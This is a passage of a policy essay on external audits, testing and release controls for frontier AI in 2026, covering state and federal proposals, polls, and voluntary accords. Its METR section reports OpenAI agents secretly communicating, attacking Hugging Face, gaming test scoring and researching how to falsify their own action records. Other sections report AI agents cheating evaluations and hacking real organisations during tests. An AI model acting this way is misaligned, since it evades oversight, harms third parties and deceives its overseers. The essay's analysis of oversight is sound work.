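A federal proposal would address some of the weaknesses of the Illinois audit. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, large frontier developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, CAISI could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

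These verifiers would check compliance and also judge whether the company's framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a company could no longer pass just by following a weak framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) adds that the first review would come within a year of the act's passage, with another every six months. CAISI could order extra reviews after a serious incident or a major change to a model. Verifiers might also have to correct an earlier favourable finding if a model turned out to have unexpected abilities.

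The verifiers would report to CAISI, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too, including nonpublic material, so officials would learn more than they will in Illinois. But the draft would not require companies to get a verifier's approval before each release. For three years, it would also override state laws on the development of AI models, probably including Illinois's audit requirement.

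Rep. Lori Trahan's office argues for private verifiers in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), calling them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". That is plausible in a field where tests go out of date within months. But the company would choose its own verifier from the licensed ones, and the draft would protect verifiers from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This protection might attract more firms, but it would also remove one of an auditor's usual reasons to be careful, leaving the threat of losing the licence as the main one.

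Virginia has considered a similar system but so far has only commissioned a study. *Senate Bill No. 384* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) originally proposed that a state agency license verification organisations. The enacted version (*2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, Virginia General Assembly, 2026) directs a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. The first topics on the commission's list are fairly basic, such as whether anyone has measurable ways to determine how risky a model is. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes the idea, said in a press release that Virginia was the first state to advance verification organisations through legislation, which is true only in the sense that no other state had passed a law to study them.

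The EU code of practice comes closest to what Verasight's respondents supported. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for the serious risks the code covers, in addition to their own tests. A company can do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives any reports the evaluators write, or an explanation of why there were none. The company still chooses the evaluators, and the second exception means that a shortage of qualified evaluators weakens the rule.

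### The UK AI Security Institute and GPT-6 Astra

Most outside evaluation in 2026 depended on voluntary agreements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a government department, has examined frontier models since 2023. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

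*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, covers three OpenAI models. The testers built a simulated company network without planting a way in, so the models had to find their own. The network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a private security firm, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed attempts. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. With so few attempts, the true success rates could be somewhat lower than 100%, but a rate below about 78% is unlikely for GPT-6.2 Astra, given its 12 successes in 12 attempts.

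AISI had unusually good access. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the release, from 10 to 13 November, with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. The results show what the model could do if someone stole it or got round the safeguards, but AISI points out that they don't show how much damage a member of the public could do with the released version. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended.

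AISI said its results supported OpenAI's own view that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Outside confirmation is useful, but this was a mild test of independence because OpenAI had already announced the bad news itself. The government's testers finished before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, but their report came out about two weeks after the launch, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word until December.

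### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face gives more detail about the terms on which an outsider works. OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company over three visits and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

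OpenAI's agents were working on a hacking test, supposedly isolated from one another. The investigators found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Some had also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. A compliance audit seems very unlikely to produce findings like these.

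Access improved as the investigators asked for more. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had the agents' written reasoning and over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers at some length. If they had stopped after the planned two days, their conclusions would have rested on a small set of records chosen by the company.

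However, OpenAI decided the scope. It set the dates and excluded both its own handling of the incident and a later break-in to its systems by agents. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and it found them often unreliable. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, so METR could not rule out that its own agents had misled it.

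METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth around $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement. In return, METR could say at the top of the report whether the removals mattered, and it wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. Illinois could easily adopt this sensible safeguard. At present, the company that redacts the Illinois report also explains what it removed, and the auditor has no explicit right to comment.

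METR explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A reviewer who takes no fee can still depend on a company for the next invitation, and a rule against financial interests does not address that dependence.

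A commenter on a forum version of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted a law requiring investigations after serious incidents. The commenter's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates U.S. plane crashes. It doesn't need an airline's invitation, and the airline cannot edit its report. METR has also called for outsiders to investigate the root causes of such incidents, including the training that led to them. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

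| | Illinois audit | Draft federal act | AISI on GPT-6.2 Astra | METR on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Company's compliance | Compliance, and whether the framework is good enough | Model's hacking ability | Agents' behaviour in one incident |
| **Who chooses the reviewer** | Company | Company, from licensed verifiers | Voluntary arrangement | Company |
| **Who pays** | Company | Company | UK government | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models |
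| **Access** | Necessary materials, possibly without note-taking | Necessary materials, with security limits | Model before release, safeguards off, for four days | Six days on site, about 1,300 agent records |
| **Who sees the results** | Public and officials, after the company's redactions | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in | Public, two weeks after the launch | Public, after the company's redactions |

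### Too few auditors and no settled standards

Several technology trade groups opposed the Illinois audit as premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. PYMNTS reports that TechNet, which had polled voters on state AI laws, warned that Illinois would be asking private companies to make highly subjective safety judgements without clear national standards.

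The shortage of people is real. Three specialists needed a great deal of computing power to study one week of one incident, and they still could not read most of the evidence themselves. But the Illinois audit is a smaller job and probably applies to not many more than a dozen companies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the 2028 start gives auditors time to prepare, and that the requirement will create demand for their skills. A shortage is a bigger problem for pre-release testing of every frontier model, where a delay of a few weeks could cost a company a great deal. The federal draft addresses the shortage by raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year and letting it pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants.

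The lack of standards matters less for a compliance audit than TechNet suggested. The Illinois auditor only has to decide whether the company did what its framework and the act required, not whether a model is safe. The auditor must still use some judgement, for instance about which deviations are "material". The objection is stronger against the federal draft, whose verifiers would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

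The results of model evaluations can change with the conditions of the test. Posts on AISI's blog report that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, and that letting a model use more computing power changes how capable it appears. Two competent evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. They should at least publish enough about their methods for others to see why their conclusions differ.

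The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting. Those standards did not exist when Congress made audits compulsory in the 1930s for companies that sell shares to the public. In 1938, McKesson & Robbins, a drug company with audited accounts, was found to have invented about $19 million of assets. Its auditors had never inspected the stock in the warehouses, because the profession did not require it. Accountants made such inspections compulsory the following year and adopted general standards about a decade later. This history gives some support to the Illinois approach of requiring audits before standards exist, but investors lost money before some of the standards were in place.

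Illinois has used the word "audit" before without defining it. According to the Illinois CPA Society's *Illinois State Board of Elections Campaign Committee Audits*, the state's accountants had to work out with the elections board what kind of check the law required for political campaign committees. The NYU centre suggests a similar fix for AI, with the emergency management agency publishing non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The guidance would help only if companies also wrote frameworks specific enough to check.

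### When the company picks and pays

Other critics think such audits will be too soft, and I expect their objection to be the least likely to fade.

Their evidence is stronger than the trade groups'. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and slightly more for other services. It approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, requiring the lead auditor to rotate, and creating a public board to inspect audit firms. Illinois has not expressly adopted any of these rules, although its ban on financial interests might prohibit some of the same conduct.

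The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the problem more directly in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories went on to pollute less.

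A smokestack is easier to measure than an AI company's internal controls. The trial also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one mattered. It is still good evidence that the person who picks and pays the auditor affects the findings. Illinois could try assigning auditors itself without setting up much new administration. The state can already charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of running the act, as Levi and colleagues explain, and legislators could have a similar fund pay the auditors the state assigns. A milder option is to have officials approve the auditors. A New Mexico Legislature bill on audits of public agencies requires the state auditor to approve any independent auditor.

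### The risks of letting outsiders in

An outside tester may need a model without its safeguards, which is also the version most useful to criminals. The tests can also go wrong. In the summer of 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its hacking evaluations. According to AISI's account, the exercise involved seven models and 122 runs on simulated networks. By October, the institute had changed the security of its test environment and said that more work remained.

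The attack on Hugging Face showed that a company that does all its own testing runs the same risk, so it is a better argument for secure test environments than for keeping outsiders away. Each additional tester still adds another place where something can go wrong. Evaluators can reduce the danger by working on the company's own computers, so that the model never leaves them. A compliance auditor mostly needs documents and interviews, and may not have to run the model.

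Security rules can also make a review less useful. An auditor who is not allowed to take notes or keep copies will struggle to defend a criticism that the company disputes. The Illinois act lets the company impose such restrictions to protect trade secrets as well as public safety, but does not specify who decides whether they go too far.

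## Required or voluntary, and who may stop a release

The law determines whether a company has to act on the findings of a safety test or an audit. Suppose a company is three weeks from releasing a new model. It decides that more than two break-ins in ten attacks on a simulated hospital network would make the model too dangerous to release. It then runs the test, and the model breaks in seven times.

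If the company had only made a voluntary promise to run such tests, it could postpone the release, add safeguards and test again. It could also decide that its limit had been too strict, raise it to eight and release the model on schedule. Either way, it would not have to disclose the result. Breaking a public promise carries some legal risk, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has sued companies for ignoring their own privacy policies. Because of that risk, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise very little.

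Under a duty to test and report, the company would have to disclose the seven break-ins but could release the model anyway. Hospitals would at least know to strengthen their defences. The laws in California, New York and Illinois go slightly further by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If the company's framework rules out releasing a model above the limit, releasing one would break the law. The company could still rewrite the framework, as long as it did so publicly.

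If the company had to pass the test, it could not release the model until the model broke in no more than twice in ten attempts. No official would have to make a decision, so the company would know what result it needed. But a pass mark needs a rule about retakes. If new safeguards cut the model's true break-in rate to 40%, it would still have about a one-in-six chance of passing a single test by luck, and about a 60% chance of passing at least one of five tests. The company could also train the model to fail at attacking that particular simulated hospital while remaining good at attacking real ones.

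Officials with the power to block a release could look at the test result and then forbid the release, limit it to vetted security firms, or allow it because rival models can already do the same. They could also stop a model that had passed every test if someone found a new danger the day before launch. A blocking power is therefore more flexible than a pass mark, and harder for a company to plan around.

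The effect of a power to block also depends a lot on what happens if officials do nothing. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until it has proved its case to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and won approval, so a slow official keeps the drug off the market. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and usually wait 30 days, or longer if officials ask for more information. They can then go ahead unless the government persuades a court to stop them.

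### Polls on required testing and on delaying a release

Few polls ask about these degrees of obligation separately. The closest is a survey of 750 Republican voters that the polling company Morning Consult conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) from 8 to 10 May 2026, with a margin of error of ±4 points. ARI was not neutral. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals* reports that, in the week ARI released the results, it also wrote to the White House to recommend mandatory testing of frontier models, enforced by a permanent office in the Commerce Department.

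| ARI question | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing for national security risks before release | 76% | 12% | 11% |
| Independent security testing required by law | 71% | 17% for voluntary testing, 12% for none | Not offered |
| Required audits by independent third parties | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| Federal power to delay a release if experts find a serious threat | 81% | 8% | 10% |
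| "Big Tech" companies should not be allowed to police themselves | 82% | 11% | 7% |

The 71% to 17% result does not isolate support for a legal requirement, because the mandatory option also had independent testing, while in the voluntary one companies tested their own systems. Some respondents may have cared more about who did the testing than about whether the law required it. The AI Policy Institute's result of 65% to 22% for required over voluntary government review is a better measure of support for a requirement, since the government was the reviewer in both cases.

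The order of ARI's questions may also have raised support for mandatory testing. Before the question on it, respondents read that President Trump was considering federal tests and wanted "some safeguards" on advanced AI. Many Republicans would take that as a cue to support testing. A political cue had the opposite effect in Verasight's experiment, where Bernie Sanders's name lowered Republican support for public ownership.

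Answers to another ARI question suggest that many respondents did not distinguish carefully between degrees of obligation. Half the sample wanted a safety review like the FDA's for new medicines, 41% wanted the government to approve AI systems before release, and 9% chose neither. The first two options are nearly the same, because an FDA review ends in a decision on approval. Together they drew 91%, although two questions earlier 29% of the same people had preferred voluntary testing or none. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have rejected mandatory testing and then chosen government review or approval.

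The 81% who would let the government delay a release were asked about an easy case, in which "national security experts" had already found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat and the delay would last only until the company dealt with it. Verasight also found 81% support, among adults of all parties, for a federal power to block, and its question also assumed a system "found to pose a risk". Neither poll asked about a case in which the experts disagree, when a blocking power would be most contentious.

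The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, had YouGov survey 1,000 Americans on 7 May. The institute's *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 82% of voters supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. Support was 90% among 2024 Trump voters and 79% among Harris voters. On a second question, which did not present testing as White House policy, support was about the same in both groups. This is consistent with some Harris voters reacting to the White House rather than to testing, though the second question also differed in other ways.

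At that point, officials had not decided whether vetting would be mandatory. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had talked of releasing AI systems only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". But Mitchell (2026) reports in *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* that officials were still considering whether to make vetting compulsory for companies seeking government contracts or voluntary for everyone, while the New York Times had reported that it would be required for all frontier models. We can't tell from the 82% figure which version voters had in mind, and the one Trump signed in June was voluntary.

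Only one of these pollsters, the Program for Public Consultation, told respondents what would happen to a system that failed. In an earlier survey, it said such a system "would not be approved for general use", and 76% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats still favoured the test. This is the clearest evidence of support for requiring systems to pass, but the question was about software that makes decisions about people, not frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, which appears to be about the program's 2026 survey of competitive states and districts, describes the test more broadly as one "to ensure that AI models are safe".

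### Who should hold the power

The Program for Public Consultation found that between 75% and 83% of respondents in the same competitive states and districts favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI programs, define best practices and "enforce regulation". Support among Republicans was at least 66%. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), published on 2 October, reports that 74% of voters in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The Harvard CAPS/Harris poll surveys more than 2,000 registered voters online every month, according to HarrisX's *Our Partnerships*.

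These figures show support for an institution more than for a particular duty, because an agency could have any or none of the powers in the hospital example. The word "bipartisan" may also have attracted support, though the agencies that oversee AI need not be bipartisan. The Commerce Department, for example, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic in June, answers to the president.

Voters seem reluctant to have the president oversee AI. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should do so, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry came first because support for government oversight was split, with half of respondents choosing either the states or Congress.

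The answer changes again when a poll includes independent experts as an option. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Americans trusted independent experts most to regulate AI, ahead of both government and industry. It also found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Experts can test a model, but they can't stop a company from releasing it unless a law gives them that authority or requires officials to act on their findings.

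### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", set up a voluntary system. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the order asks developers to submit frontier models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", including companies that run critical infrastructure. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for deciding which models qualify and measuring what they can do.

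The company with the hospital-hacking model could decline to take part. If it submitted the model, officials might confirm the result, and hospitals among the trusted partners could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before criminals had it. That benefit doesn't depend on anyone's power to stop the release. But the public would probably not see the result of a classified test, so the order offers little of the disclosure that Verasight's respondents supported.

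The administration did build on the defensive part. On 14 July it launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which government departments and AI developers use frontier models to find software flaws faster, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists objects that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, even though the status brings early access to the most advanced models. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess models before the responsible agencies make the final decision.

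Voluntary arrangements can also disappear quietly. On 5 May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI promised to cooperate with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Mitchell reported that the department had deleted the details from its website by mid-May.

Pressure for stronger measures grew over the summer. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 17 July that the administration was considering a new watchdog agency to vet frontier models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

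### The accord of 29 September 2026

The administration's next step was another voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which had been part of the May agreement, is not on the list.

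Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists four layers of protection:

1. Controls on the company's models, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems.
2. Internal monitoring of the models and the controls.
3. An independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of the company's board, which reviews the reports of the internal and external auditors.

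The four steps do not include publishing the results. If the company with the hospital-hacking model had signed, its staff would record the seven break-ins, an auditor might ask why the safeguards had not prevented them, and some of its directors would read the report. The company alone would then decide whether to release the model. An auditor could make it harder for managers to hide a bad result from the board, which would be useful in a company where staff warnings do not reach the top. But an auditor could not stop a board that knows the risk and accepts it from releasing the model.

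Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a means of enforcing it. Duball also notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the FTC. The FTC would be the natural agency to sue a company that misled customers about its safety promises.

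The accord does leave room for a law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps." Zuckerberg also described it as a start, not "the only thing we will ever do".

The four commitments originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company promised that by 31 December it would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

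The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors are supposed to check, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Hiring them early may be sensible if they help improve the standards, although they would then be judging rules they had helped write. As of early December the accord had produced no audit results, so there is no evidence yet on whether it makes models safer.

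Companies are also making other voluntary promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development that followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. Companies can choose which pledges to sign, and Microsoft signed this one but had not signed Trump's.

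### The case for self-policing

The administration bases its argument on the difficulty of the subject. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump said after the September meeting. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that technological progress had made a House task force's earlier legislative proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". A law written around one test could easily be out of date by the time it took effect, while the six companies could change their controls the week after they discovered a new danger.

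Companies also have reasons to be careful without a law. Trump said of AI leaders that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, and that they will be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A serious accident could ruin a developer's reputation and bring regulation on the whole industry. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

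David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects to compulsory rules for another reason. Axios reported that he called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can benefit from strict rules because they can more easily afford to comply. If testing and delay cost $20 million per model, that would be 4% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.1% for one that takes in $20 billion. Verasight found that 43% of its respondents shared the suspicion that AI companies proposed regulation mainly to benefit themselves.

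Sacks's objection to industry influence is a good reason to exempt small developers, as the state laws mostly do, and to distrust any rule that a leading company drafts. But it also applies to self-policing, which can hardly reduce that influence. According to Zuckerberg, the leaders of the companies that must follow the accord drafted its principles themselves.

Events in 2026 also weaken the case for relying on companies' self-interest. OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to avoid hacking other companies, but both ended up doing so. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the attack on Hugging Face. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected the consequences of such incidents to grow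 as models improve.

Competition makes voluntary restraint harder. If the invented company holds back its model for three months while a rival releases a similar one, hospitals are no safer and the company has lost customers. Each company might be willing to wait if the others had to wait too, but a promise that anyone can drop doesn't assure them of that.

### Amodei's case for legislation

Amodei signed the accord and two months later asked for a law. At the White House he had said that AI carried "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he outlined the law he wanted. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test the models and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block training that was too risky. A company would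 also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

A law of this kind would solve the competition problem among American companies, because all of them would face the same delay. It would also cover dangers that arise before a model is released, which a power to stop releases would not cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests, and someone could steal a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release. Stopping the release of the hospital-hacking model would keep it from customers but leave it on the company's computers, perhaps with its safeguards off. A power over training could stop the company from making an even more capable version until it showed that it could contain this one.

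However, training is harder to judge than a release, because officials can test a finished model but have to predict what an untrained one will be able to do. They could base their forecast on the results of earlier or smaller models, but it would miss a surprising jump in ability. Cautious officials would block some harmless projects. Mandatory checks during training would help, because officials could let the company begin and stop it only if a test gave a bad result.

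Anthropic has an interest in this debate because it is a leading developer that can afford to comply. That doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, and the law would restrict Anthropic too. Amodei also opposes a general pause in AI development, so his plan would slow down particular projects while the leading companies stayed in business. A sceptic could see this as moderation or as a sign that the plan would suit those companies.

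### Is reporting enough?

California's and New York's AI safety laws require developers to report, but don't explicitly give officials the power to block a release. This approach has advantages beyond political compromise. Legislators don't have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and officials don't have to predict the effects of a technology that its own developers don't fully understand. Customers, investors and journalists can each respond to a bad result, and the response doesn't depend on all of them judging it correctly.

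Reporting can also make lawsuits more effective. If the invented company published its seven break-ins and released the model, and criminals then used it against a hospital, the company would struggle to argue in court that nobody had foreseen the danger. Duball, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic has already warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share sale, and that OpenAI faces a class action over Hugging Face.

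The argument is strongest when the people at risk can protect themselves. A business that reads about an unreliable coding model can buy another one. But a patient in a hospital that criminals have shut down was never the AI company's customer and could not have refused the risk. A court can award compensation afterwards, but the company may not be able to pay for a catastrophe, and no payment can undo a death. The case for stopping some releases in advance rests on such harms and is much weaker for a model that merely gives poor advice to people who chose to use it.

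### The danger of a power to block

The power to block a release can also do harm. An official who approves a dangerous model may face a public inquiry, but hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost when a safe model is blocked, so officials have a reason to be too cautious. Blocking a model can even weaken cybersecurity, since a model that finds security flaws in hospital networks could also help hospitals fix them. Limited release to defenders, as in the executive order, is often better than a complete ban.

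Delay tends to favour large companies. One with many products can wait three months for a decision, while a start-up with a single model may run out of money. A deadline would reduce this problem, especially if the model could go on sale when officials missed it, as in merger control. But an overworked agency might then let a dangerous model through by default. Allowing officials to extend the deadline for a stated reason would make this less likely, but they could also use extensions to wear a company down.

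The most serious objection to letting the government stop a release is that officials could abuse the power for political ends. In June the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when US export controls led the company to switch off its newest models. Even if officials sincerely feared an attack, their 90-minute ultimatum gave the company little chance to contest the evidence. Companies may also try to buy goodwill. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Their giving doesn't show that donations influenced any decision about a model, but a broad power over releases would give companies another reason to donate.

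The same episode is also the best argument for writing a blocking power into law. The government has already used export controls to force a model off the market, so companies could still face interference without a new law. A statute could require officials to show evidence of a specific danger, give their reasons in writing and defend the decision quickly before a judge. It could also give the decision to a bipartisan body whose members the president could not easily dismiss, though the courts might not allow that much independence.

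These safeguards would work only if officials had to use the new procedure. If Congress still let them use the export controls to block releases, an administration in a hurry could choose those instead because they are faster.

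## What majority support gives lawmakers reason to do

Supporters of AI safety laws often go straight from a poll to a bill: most people want this, so legislators should pass it. The argument depends on four premises:

1. Majorities in both parties favour mandatory disclosure and outside review.
2. The bill would do what the poll question described.
3. Public support would last through a partisan fight.
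4. Majority opinion on a technical matter is a reason to legislate.

A lawmaker could accept every percentage in the polls and still have good grounds to doubt some of these.

### Majorities in both parties

Democrats and Republicans support these requirements at similar rates in Verasight's survey, only two points apart on disclosure and four on outside review. Surveys with random samples find similar agreement on the general aim. Balara reports that in the Fox News poll of May 2026, 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans put the public interest ahead of innovation. Among all voters, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

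AP-NORC found that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 76% of Democrats. The parties also disagree on some of the details of regulation. In the May Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

Members of Congress don't seem to be far apart either. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The party averages were close on safety and regulation and differed widely only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who says voters showed no such party split on data centres.

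### The measure in the question and the measure in the bill

Each of the laws, proposals and agreements below provides some of what Verasight asked about.

| | Results made public | Outside reviewer | Before release | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summaries, which the company may redact | Not required | Summaries due by release day | Yes |
| New York | Same as California | Not required | Summaries due by release day | Yes, from 2027 |
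| Illinois | Same as California | Yearly audit of the company's compliance, from 2028 | Summaries due by release day, but the audit can come later | Yes, from 2027 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Verifiers report to officials | Licensed verifier, every six months after the first review | No approval needed | Only if Congress passes it |
| September accord | No | Auditor whom the company hires | No | No |
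| EU code | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Yes | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding |

Only the EU code provides for outside testing of a model before release. No American law or proposal in the table contains the review that 89% of Verasight's respondents supported. The polls are therefore better evidence for a law requiring that review, which nobody has passed, than for any of the three existing laws.

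A supporter of the Illinois law could often fairly infer that people who want a review before every release would accept a yearly audit as a start. The inference doesn't hold when the audit replaces a stronger measure, or when people take an audit of paperwork as proof that someone has tested the model.

Someone who favours outside review might support or oppose the draft Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan would do too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The AI Policy Institute found that half of voters would let states regulate until Congress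 passes a law, but those voters could disagree about whether this draft is good enough.

Real bills also contain far more than a survey question can describe. The draft ran to 269 pages (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the draft. It covers model cards (documents much like system cards), independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Its sponsors still want uniform national rules in place of differing state ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), so voters would face much the same trade-off.

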